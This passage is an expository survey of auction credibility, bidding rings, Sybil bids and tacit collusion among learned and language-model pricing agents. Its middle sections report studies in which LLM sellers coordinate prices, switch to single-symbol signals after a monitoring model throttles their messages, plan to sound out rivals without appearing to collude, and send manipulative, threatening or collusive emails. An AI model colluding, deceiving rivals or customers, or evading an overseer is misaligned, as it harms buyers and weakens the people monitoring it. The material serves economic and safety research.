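The operator may also break the rule it announced. Suppose a buyer runs its own second-price reverse auction and receives bids of 4 from A and 6 from B. It should pay A 6, which is B's bid, but it could claim that the runner-up bid 4.1. A cannot detect the lie, because a rival might really have bid 4.1. If A expects this, it has a reason to bid more than its cost.

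*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) analyzes this kind of cheating. It assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and breaks the rules only in ways no single bidder can detect. For example, a bidder that offers $100 in an ordinary second-price auction and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone else bid $99. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by cheating in this way. The paper proves that a revenue-maximizing auction can have at most two of the three properties in this table.

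| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clock | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays or receives its own bid, so the auctioneer can't change the price by misstating a rival's bid. In a clock auction, an auctioneer who cheats risks losing the sale. If B leaves when the price has fallen to 6, the buyer could pretend that B is still there and keep lowering the price, but A might then leave too. If the buyer started the clock at the best price to offer a lone seller, the risk of losing A outweighs the expected saving. The theorem assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution.

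If a clock auction is too expensive to run, as it may be for one-cent jobs, the practical options are a first-price auction or a second-price auction with some outside check on the operator.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if a seller's cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, because the seller can manipulate the reserve price. The ascending clock auction remains credible. Akbarpour and Li quote a trade newsletter's report that online ad auctioneers raised their price floors after the bids came in. This is easy to hide when the reserve is learned from past sales, because a bidder can't tell whether the operator based a new reserve on last week's sales or set it after reading the bid.

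Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, extend the result to services that share limited capacity. In their calculations, an operator could use fake bids to raise its revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the market's total welfare, without changing the efficiency of the allocation. They propose two remedies:

- The operator publishes the bids, or bidders commit to sealed bids that everyone can check later.
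- A separate party handles the payments, and the operator has no stake in them. Even a small ownership share brings back the reason to cheat.

The second remedy would also remove the platform's reason to rank by payment in Affonso's simulation. Neither remedy stops an integrator that sells bundled resources from understating its capacity when it receives a share of the payments.

Publishing the bids may not expose fake ones. In tests by Lovén and colleagues, the public check caught fake bids only when it compared the bidders with a roster of known participants. A permissionless market has no such roster, and its operator can bid from a new wallet.

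## Bidding rings and false identities in truthful auctions

A truthful auction protects a buyer only from dishonest sellers who act alone. In the security check example, sellers A, B and C have costs of 4, 6 and 9 tenths of a cent, and under the second-price rule A wins and receives 6. If A pays B to withdraw, C's bid becomes the lowest rival bid and A receives 9. The buyer pays an extra 3, which A and B can share.

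This does not contradict Vickrey's proof. B earns nothing from the auction whether it bids 6 or withdraws, so any side payment makes it better off. A ring of A and C would gain nothing, because B's bid would still set the price. If all three sellers join, only the buyer's reserve price limits what they can charge.

The ring also needs little enforcement. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, point out that the strongest member of a ring bids as it would without one, so the others have no reason to bid against it. B could take the job from A only by bidding below 4, and would then lose money. In a first-price auction, however, A has to raise its bid to almost 9 to profit from the ring. B can then bid slightly less and make nearly 3, either openly or, as *Bidder collusion* notes, through a shill (a stand-in bidder). To keep B from doing this, A would have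 to give it nearly the whole gain.

Side payments can still fail under either rule. Marshall and Marx describe a 1985 US government timber auction in which three companies agreed who would win and how to divide the logs. The winner never shared the logs, and the head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness. AI agents could make such payments more easily, for example by disguising them as x402 purchases, which the recipient can check on a public blockchain.

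### Losing bidders who win together

When a VCG auction sells several items, even bidders who would lose if everyone bid honestly can profit by forming a ring. Suppose buyer Q offers 10 for two server slots and has no use for just one. Buyers P and R each want one slot and value it at 3. If everyone bids honestly, Q wins and pays 6. The table shows what P and R can do.

| P's report | R's report | Winner | P pays | R pays | P's gain | R's gain |
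|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | P and R | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | P and R | 7 | 0 | −4 | 3 |

In the second row, the others get a reported value of 10 without P and still get 10 with P, because R gets a slot. P therefore pays nothing, and the same reasoning applies to R. The seller's revenue falls from 6 to zero, and slots worth 10 to Q go to buyers who value them at 6 in total. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the same example with two spectrum licenses and values in billions of dollars.

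The third row shows the risk. R's high report protects P from having to pay, but R gains 3 whether or not it keeps its promise, so P has to trust R.

A single party with two wallets does not have this problem. Suppose one buyer values each slot at 3 and the pair at 6. Under its own name, it could outbid Q only by paying 10 for slots worth 6. If it registers as both P and R and reports 10 under each name, it gets both slots for free and gains 6. The ring and the Sybil identities submit the same reports, so VCG produces the same allocation and payments. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) expresses the difference as a function that maps each identity to the principal that owns it. The reports do not reveal this function to the auction.

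The manipulation works because Q needs both slots. If Q valued each slot separately at 5, P and R would each pay 5 for something worth 3. Ausubel and Milgrom show that neither a ring of losing bidders nor a bidder using false identities can profit under VCG if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. If even one bidder does not, some valuations by the other bidders make these manipulations profitable. Identical data queries are usually substitutes, but the steps of a workflow are not if each is useless without the rest.

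### One seller posing as a team

In a reverse auction, a seller can increase its profit by pretending that its work requires several participants. Suppose a seller can do a whole job for 4 and the next best offer is 10. If it bids as one agent, VCG pays it 10, for a profit of 6. If it instead splits the job into two steps and registers a separate agent for each, both agents bid their cost of 2. The buyer would need the rival at 10 if either agent were missing, so VCG pays each agent 10 minus the other's bid of 2, or 8. The seller receives 16 for the same work, for a profit of 12. If both agents bid zero, each receives 10, and the profit rises to 16.

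*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) calls this self-division. It is possible only when the buyer does not know which steps the job needs. This is realistic in agent markets, since A2A does not show the buyer a provider's internal plan. The paper also studies identifier splitting, in which a seller that owns several steps bids on them under different names.

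Separate sellers can manipulate VCG in the same way. In the earlier example of three specialists with costs of 1 each and a generalist with a cost of 10, honest specialists receive 8 each. If all three bid zero, each receives 10, and the buyer pays 30 instead of 24. *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions* (Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam, 2010) proves that bidding zero is the best strategy for such rings. It also shows that collusion can let a more expensive team win. If two sellers with costs of 2 each compete with a team whose total cost is 3, they can win by both bidding zero. Each then receives 3, for a joint profit of 2.

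A ring can earn even more if every possible team includes at least one of its members. Suppose the generalist forms a ring with one specialist and bids 100. VCG still picks the three specialists, but the one in the ring now receives 98 and can share it with the generalist. Without a reserve price, the payment has no upper limit.

Members of a bidding ring may disagree about how to divide the gain. In an example by Bachrach and colleagues, one pair of sellers can gain 12 by colluding on its own and a more expensive pair can gain 4, but all four together can gain only 12, so no division gives each pair as much as it could gain alone. Stable divisions exist in several simpler cases, and a single owner of several identities doesn't need to divide the gain at all.

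### What the impossibility theorems say

In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Goldberg and Hartline (2004) call a mechanism *t*-truthful if no group of up to *t* bidders can raise its total payoff by misreporting, even if its members can pay one another. They prove that for *t* of 2 or more, a mechanism is *t*-truthful if and only if it uses posted prices, which are take-it-or-leave-it offers that do not depend on anyone's bid. A mechanism that resists collusion by pairs therefore resists it by groups of any size. The theorem assumes that each bidder's only private information is its value for winning, and that losers pay nothing.

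The proof considers how one bidder's report could affect another's payoff:

1. Suppose P changes its bid from *v* to *b*. Let *x*(*v*) and *x*(*b*) be its chances of winning with each bid. If P's true value is *v*, the change costs P at most (*b* − *v*)(*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*)).
2. R cannot gain more than P loses, or the two would form a ring.
3. Divide the change into *k* equal steps, and apply the same argument to each step as if P's true value were the bid at its start. The limits on R's gain now add up to only 1/*k* of the original limit.
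4. As *k* grows, this total shrinks to zero. P's bid therefore cannot affect R's payoff at all.

Other papers arrive at posted prices under different assumptions. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* considers sellers whose unit costs rise with output and who can exchange both money and goods. To resist collusion, the buyer must offer a fixed price per unit. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, study rules for blockchain transaction fees and consider only collusion that is itself incentive-compatible and individually rational for everyone involved. They also arrive at posted prices when there is a single bidder.

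A weaker and more common standard, group-strategyproofness, requires only that no ring can benefit one member without hurting another. Goldberg and Hartline show why this offers little protection when members can pay one another. Suppose 100 buyers share a fixed cost of $100 equally, and the rule serves the largest group whose members all claim to value the service at least as much as their share. One buyer values the service at $0.99, 98 value it at $1 and one values it at $100. If all are honest, only the last buyer is served and pays the whole $100. If the first buyer instead claims a value of $1, everyone is served and pays $1. The first buyer loses one cent and the last gains $99, so a small side payment from the last to the first makes both better off.

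For false identities, the main result comes from Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. Combinatorial auctions let participants bid on packages of items. Yokoo and colleagues call such an auction false-name-proof if honest bidding under one name is a dominant strategy, and they prove that no false-name-proof auction is always efficient. The two server slots can illustrate the proof, with Q now offering 12 for the pair:

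1. P and R value one slot each at 7. An efficient auction serves them, because 14 is more than 12. P would have won with any report above 5, so a truthful auction cannot charge it more than 5. The same goes for R.
2. Replace P and R with one buyer that values each slot at 7 and the pair at 14. This buyer should win both slots. Since it could pose as P and R, a false-name-proof auction cannot charge it more than 10.
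3. Now suppose the buyer values each slot at only 5.5 and the pair at 11. Q should win. But the buyer can claim to value each slot at 7, win both and pay at most 10, for a gain of at least 1.

The auction therefore cannot be both efficient and false-name-proof. The theorem applies when bidders may have any values for packages, but if the items are substitutes for every bidder, VCG has both properties. Procurement has a similar limit. Iwasaki and colleagues cite a proof by Du and colleagues that no auction for a chain of tasks is both efficient and false-name-proof when one seller can own several of the tasks. Suyama and Yokoo find that a VCG-type auction for several tasks is also vulnerable to false names when sellers compete on quality as well as price.

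A rule that resists false identities may still allow rings. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two buyers and two substitute items. Each buyer values its favorite item at 10, the other at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets its favorite, pays 8 and gains 2. If both claim to want only their favorites, each pays nothing and gains 10. Conversely, a lottery at a fixed price can resist rings, in the weaker sense, but not false identities, because a bidder can buy more chances by entering under more names.

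### What each protection costs

A posted price is resistant to bidding rings because it doesn't depend on bids, but the seller loses the information that bids contain. Goldberg and Hartline consider a seller that can serve everyone and knows only that values lie between 1 and *h*. In the worst case, its expected revenue is at most 1/ln *h* of what the best single price would earn, or about 22% for *h* = 100. A seller that revises its price after each sale recovers some of the lost information, but buyers can again gain by refusing offers strategically.

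Limited capacity creates another problem. A seller that promises one slot to several buyers at fixed prices may sell it twice. If the seller instead serves whoever accepts first, each buyer's chance of getting the slot depends on what the others do, so the strict guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the price is 5, and P, who values the slot at 6, arrives before R, who values it at 10. R could pay P to step aside, raising their joint gain from 1 to 5. This ring is harmless because the seller still receives 5 and the slot goes to the buyer who values it most.

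Goldberg and Hartline also designed auctions that resist small rings with high probability. One of these auctions counts how many buyers would accept each candidate price, rounds each count down to the nearest point on a randomly placed grid, and charges the price with the highest estimated revenue. A small ring can lower the price only if it moves a count across a grid point. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the ring's size divided by the number of winners. This may work for a data service with thousands of buyers, but not for a job with a single winner.

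**Identity fees.** A one-time registration fee discourages false identities only if it exceeds what they earn over their lifetime. If the amounts in the split-workflow example are tenths of a cent, dividing the job into two honest halves earns the seller an extra 0.6 cents per job. The seller would recover a $1 fee for the second identity after 167 jobs. A $10 fee would take ten times as many jobs to recover, but it would also exclude many honest sellers. Most of the x402 payees that Ling and colleagues found in the public catalogue had never earned that much. Charging a fee for every bid would break individual rationality.

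Iwasaki and colleagues instead penalize larger teams in the ranking. Their rule doubles a team's total bid once for each member after the first, picks the team with the lowest adjusted total, and pays each winner the highest bid with which it would still have won. In the split-workflow example, the two halves have an adjusted total of 8 and still beat the rival's 10, but each receives only 3, so the seller earns 6 instead of the 10 it would receive under one name. Even if both halves bid zero, they receive 10 in total, no more than under one name.

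The penalty also affects real teams. The three specialists' total bid of 3 becomes 12, so they lose to the generalist, whose cost is 10. The work now costs 7 more than necessary, although the buyer here pays 12 instead of the 24 it would pay under VCG. In the worst case, payments under this rule can exceed a competitive benchmark by a factor that doubles with each additional task. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof rule can avoid this exponential growth. Their rule also assumes that each seller really owns only one task. For sellers with several, they propose fixed penalties and a maximum total cost, but then the buyer sometimes hires nobody.

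**Ownership disclosure.** A marketplace could require every bidder to reveal its owner, but someone would have to verify the owners, so entry would no longer be permissionless. Ethereum's ERC-8004 does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard itself lists Sybil manipulation as a security risk. The same false identities can post ratings.

Publishing the owners' names can help rings. Marshall and Marx explain that many rings collect money from the member that wins and share it among the others. A member can avoid paying by winning under a second bidder number, unless the auctioneer reveals who is behind each number. They therefore recommend limiting what bidders learn about one another, though they expect this to work less well against cartels whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Agents that meet in thousands of auctions may be closer to that case.

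Secrecy also gives a dishonest operator more room to cheat. The public check for fake bids that Lovén and colleagues tested needed a roster of known participants, which a ring could also use. A marketplace might instead disclose the owners' names to an independent auditor without making them public. Even then, two separate owners could collude.

An auditor could also look for bids that move together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) first removes the part of each agent's bids that features of the order, such as its size and urgency, can explain. If the auditor leaves urgency out of this step, two agents that both charge more for urgent work may look as if they are colluding.

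Requiring more bidders can make matters worse. Russian oil and gas lease auctions required at least two registered bidders. Marshall and Marx found that many auctions with exactly two bidders ended after a single bid, and that many of the participants never won a lease. They conclude that many of these auctions had only one real bidder, which had registered twice or arranged for someone else to register.

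### Language-model sellers that can exchange messages

The theorems describe what a ring can gain, but experiments are needed to show whether agents will try to form one. Two studies gave competing language models a way to send messages. Neither used a second-price or VCG auction, so they are evidence about attempts to coordinate, but not about whether models would find the manipulations above.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. In the main comparison, all agents used GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without.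 The prompt told sellers to maximize profit but did not suggest collusion. The table also includes two variations, explained below.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

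With messages, sellers asked for higher and more similar prices, and their private reasoning showed more intent to coordinate, but they earned less in total. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests about 43 sales per session instead of about 79, out of a possible 150. These figures are rough, and the confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap. Unlike B in the security check example, a seller that missed a sale here received no side payment, so the group could profit only if buyers accepted the higher prices.

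The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. Sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow, but their prices fell. One GPT-4.1 seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

Pressure from the CEO had a much larger effect. The added text warned sellers that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if margins were poor. Prices rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. The increase may not be collusion, because the instruction gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, and high prices can arise without any messages. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 balances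 supply and demand. A price above $90 is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence of collusion.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models over a longer period. In 20 simulations, each covering a year, agents (usually four) ran competing vending businesses. They could email one another and transfer money or goods, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion. A language-model classifier with access to the simulation's records labeled 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. Collusion made up about 21% of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in 40 of all emails.

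Some proposals were explicit. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same competitor. The study classified the content of the emails, so it does not show how often the proposals raised prices.

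A ring that relies on side payments also needs members that keep their promises. Agents carried out 56.9% of the transfers they promised in misaligned emails and 31.5% of those they promised in neutral ones. The first figure covers all misaligned emails, so the rate for collusive deals alone could differ.

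## Tacit collusion between learned pricing agents

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages or money if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so it may not cover this form of tacit collusion.

### How a price war can deter price cuts

Suppose two agents sell the same kind of market data, and each posts a price every round. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 per round. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 in that round, a gain of 5. If both charge the competitive price, at which neither can earn more that round by changing its own price, each earns 5.

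Now suppose the market continues indefinitely. Each seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts, and the competitive price forever after. James Friedman analyzed this strategy in 1971. A seller's patience, δ, is the value it places now on one unit of profit earned a round later. Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 15 now and 5 in every later round, or 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). If we multiply both amounts by 1 − δ, the seller should keep the high price when

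10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 5δ,

which means δ must be at least 0.5. In general, with a profit of *D* from undercutting, *C* from colluding and *N* from competing, the condition is

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

The threat is credible because the competitive price is each seller's best reply once the price war has begun. A shorter price war deters less. If the sellers return to the high price after two rounds, a seller who undercuts gains 5 now and loses 5δ + 5δ² later, so δ must be at least 0.62 to deter undercutting.

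An agent that makes thousands of sales a day should easily be patient enough to meet this condition. But charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, and the condition doesn't predict which of the two equilibria learned agents will reach.

### From Q-learning to language models

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes and repeats it. Two Q-learning sellers choose among 15 prices. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price after every pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, the seller updates the estimate for the price it just charged, moving it 15% of the way toward the profit it earned plus 0.95 times its highest estimate for the next round.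 It also tries random prices, less and less often.

Each unit costs 1, and a seller that undercuts wins some but not all of its rival's customers. The competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is 1.92. With this demand, the patience condition requires a δ of at least about 0.39, well below the learners' 0.95. In the original experiment, profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

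Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first tested language models as sellers in this market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Their instructions were to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of collusion and no demand formula. The agents could not exchange messages.

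The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each and measured prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. In one version, they told the agent not to undermine profitability, which led to profits close to the monopoly level. In the other, they pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. The average price was then 1.69, and profits were about 55% of the way to the monopoly level.

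The latest revision of Fish and colleagues' paper, from August 2026, adds 21 runs of GPT-5.2 with the prompt that had led to higher prices. In these runs, the average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also found similar behavior in repeated first-price auctions.

In another 12 runs, GPT-4 agents received an instruction that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should find collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed. This doesn't refute the theory, because the instruction set no discount rate and may have left the agents patient enough to collude.

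### When sellers use different models

In both of these experiments, the competing sellers usually ran the same software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets in which four sellers ran up to four different models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. These were the developers' cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning to the minimum. Each of 11 combinations of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without exchanging messages. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

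The profit index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
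| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Very high prices can also produce a low profit index. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Four of the all-Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit at that price.

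Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models rarely changed their prices. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at higher prices.

However, the leader earned less than its followers. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, against Gemini's 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

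Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The clearest exception was the market with one seller of each model. The other effects of mixing are tentative because none remained significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

### What a pricing agent sees

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that the same model can also set very different prices depending on the information it receives. Their main experiments used Gemini 3 Flash. Two sellers offered identical products that cost them 0.10 each, customers would pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper seller got every sale, so competition should push prices close to cost.

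In one setup, each agent saw the full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Over five runs of 300 rounds, prices stayed high and customers kept 15% of the gains from trade. In the other setup, each agent saw a summary of how its own past prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chose a set of probabilities from which the software drew its prices. Over 2,000 rounds, prices fell close to cost and customers kept 95% of the gains.

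The researchers varied the setup in Calvano and co-authors' market to find out which change mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

In a control experiment, seven standard learning algorithms competed against one another for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, although some took millions of rounds to reach them.

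When the researchers paired agents with different setups, one agent often held a high price while the other profited by charging slightly less. In one run, an agent with the full record charged the maximum of 0.36 throughout the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price in two-thirds of those rounds. In the rest, it charged one step less and took every sale, and it earned 66% of the profit overall. This resembles Lee's result that leading is costly, but each combination had only one run. In a run with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent with the full record earned 96% of the profit.

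### Sellers that choose quantities

Some sellers, perhaps including providers of computing capacity, decide how much to offer and let the market set the price. Economists call this Cournot competition. Tacit collusion in such a market means that sellers hold back output.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs of 300 rounds with two sellers, output fell to as little as half the competitive level. Average prices over the last 50 rounds ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive price.

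In three other markets, sellers began with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger sellers held back output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive amount and sometimes earned over twice its competitive profit.

As controls, the researchers paired GPT-4 with two kinds of scripted seller. GPT-4 reached the best strategy in all three runs against a seller that always produced the competitive amount, taking 30 rounds on average. Output and prices again reached the competitive level in all three runs against a seller that chose its best reply to the previous round.

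Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the high prices between GPT-4 agents were deliberate. They point out that the agents invested nearly the optimal amount, and that prices would have become competitive within a few rounds if both agents had switched to best replies. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the maximum investment was almost always best, which made it easy to learn, whereas the best output depends on what the rival will do next. In the controls, GPT-4 optimized against a predictable opponent, but another GPT-4 agent is much less predictable. Deshpande and Jacobson also did not test whether one agent would punish the other for producing more.

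*Institutional AI* (2026) used newer models in a market with two sellers and two products. According to Lee's summary of the paper, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much when paired with one another as with copies of themselves.

### Learned punishment or failure to learn

Pricing agents may keep prices high because they have learned to punish price cuts, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Or they may never have learned that undercutting is profitable, in which case prices stay high without any threat of punishment. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct.

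Pricing agents could keep prices high because they fail to learn that undercutting is more profitable. Suppose the two data sellers usually change their prices in the same round. Each earns 10 after setting a high price and 5 after a low one, but rarely the 15 it would earn by undercutting alone. Both therefore favor the high price, even though neither would punish a cut. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call a related effect "spontaneous coupling". The UCB algorithm in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues may also keep prices high through this failure to learn. It learns only from its own profits, yet two copies stayed near the maximum price for ten million rounds.

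Calvano and co-authors favored the punishment explanation. When they forced one trained seller to cut its price for one round, its rival cut too, and then both prices returned to their earlier level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that trained agents similarly punished a cut for one round and then gradually raised their prices again.

Fish and colleagues found signs of the same reasoning in GPT-4. They restarted runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. In ordinary play, agents also tended to charge less after their rival did. However, an agent may expect a price war even if its rival would never start one.

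Prices that move together are also weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a seller maximizing only its current profit would still match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. When they told an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to consider only the current round, its prices still rose and fell with its rival's.

The following tests can separate the explanations better.

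| Test | Expected result if sellers enforce the high price |
|---|---|
| Copy the market, force a price cut in one copy and compare the two | The rival cuts more than current profit would justify, and the forced cut loses money |
| Calculate the most profitable deviation against the rival's fixed strategy | No deviation pays |
| Make agents value only the current round | Prices fall to the competitive level |
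| Change the currency so that all amounts are ten times as large | Prices rise exactly tenfold |

Evidence on whether Q-learners deter deviations is mixed. In Tran and Yu's test, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the deviating seller had, and the deviation lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs and found that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But a seller that knew its rival's strategy could do much better than a one-round cut. The best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller had a profitable deviation. Calvano and co-authors had reported an equilibrium in about half of their sessions, using a different measure and training schedule.

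Other results suggest that these sellers do not have a general strategy of punishment. Forcing a seller to raise its price caused the same drop in the rival's price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs, the excess over the competitive price fell by 80%. So the sellers' responses make the simplest price cuts unprofitable, but this protects the high price only until one of them finds a better deviation.

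Tran and Yu also trained small language models on profits from the pricing game. They trained some copies of Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that always copied its opponent's last price, and others against a rival that often undercut. Each trained model then played against a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair could end up with similar prices and profits, charging about twice their cost and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

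Models trained against the copying rival did not respond to a forced price cut of 10%, so the cut was profitable. Models trained against the undercutting rival could match the cut in full, which made it unprofitable, but only four of the nine training runs against that rival produced pairs that enforced the high price this way. Even for those pairs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

Of nine models tested with prompting alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller concerned only with current profit would have followed 37% of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models seemed to follow fixed habits. For example, Qwen3-8B priced well above the monopoly level in the original currency, but at about that level when all amounts were multiplied by ten.

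As in the auction experiments, the models' written reasoning did not reliably predict their behavior. Some of the open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Lee's markets also had high prices with little sign of punishment. After round 30, Gemini and Claude followed only about a fifth of new undercuts with price cuts of their own. However, Lee did not force any price cuts, and Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so neither study establishes why prices were high in Fish and colleagues' original experiment.

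### When sellers undercut each other into bankruptcy

Language-model sellers can also compete so hard that they drive one another out of business. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in an experiment called "The Crash", in which five firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with 500 in cash, paid 1 per unit of stock and 2 per day in overhead, and left the market permanently if its cash fell below zero. Customers arrived at random, compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each model.

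| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.94 |

Firms using Gemini undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 13 of the 15 firms went bankrupt. The survivors then raised their prices, so customers paid more on average in the markets that had price wars than in the Claude markets, where every firm survived. A high average price can result from having too few sellers as well as from collusion.

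Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When customers saw only one firm each, three such firms were enough to lower the bankruptcy rate to between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on the model. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's rate fell to 0.07 only when all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five, the rate stayed above 0.65 for every model, even when every firm had the instruction.

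The researchers conclude that letting customers compare more sellers intensifies undercutting. The simulation's overhead probably explains part of this result. If every customer sees all five firms, the cheapest one takes every sale, and a firm that sells nothing spends its 500 in cash on overhead in 250 days. It can therefore go bankrupt before day 365 without ever selling below cost. Bankruptcy would probably be less common among agents that cost almost nothing while idle.

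## Market rules that weaken tacit collusion

A market operator can change the conditions in which sellers' agents learn, though it can't choose how they learn. It decides who may sell, what sellers see after each round and which offers customers see. It can also fine sellers that keep prices high.

### More sellers and more varied agents

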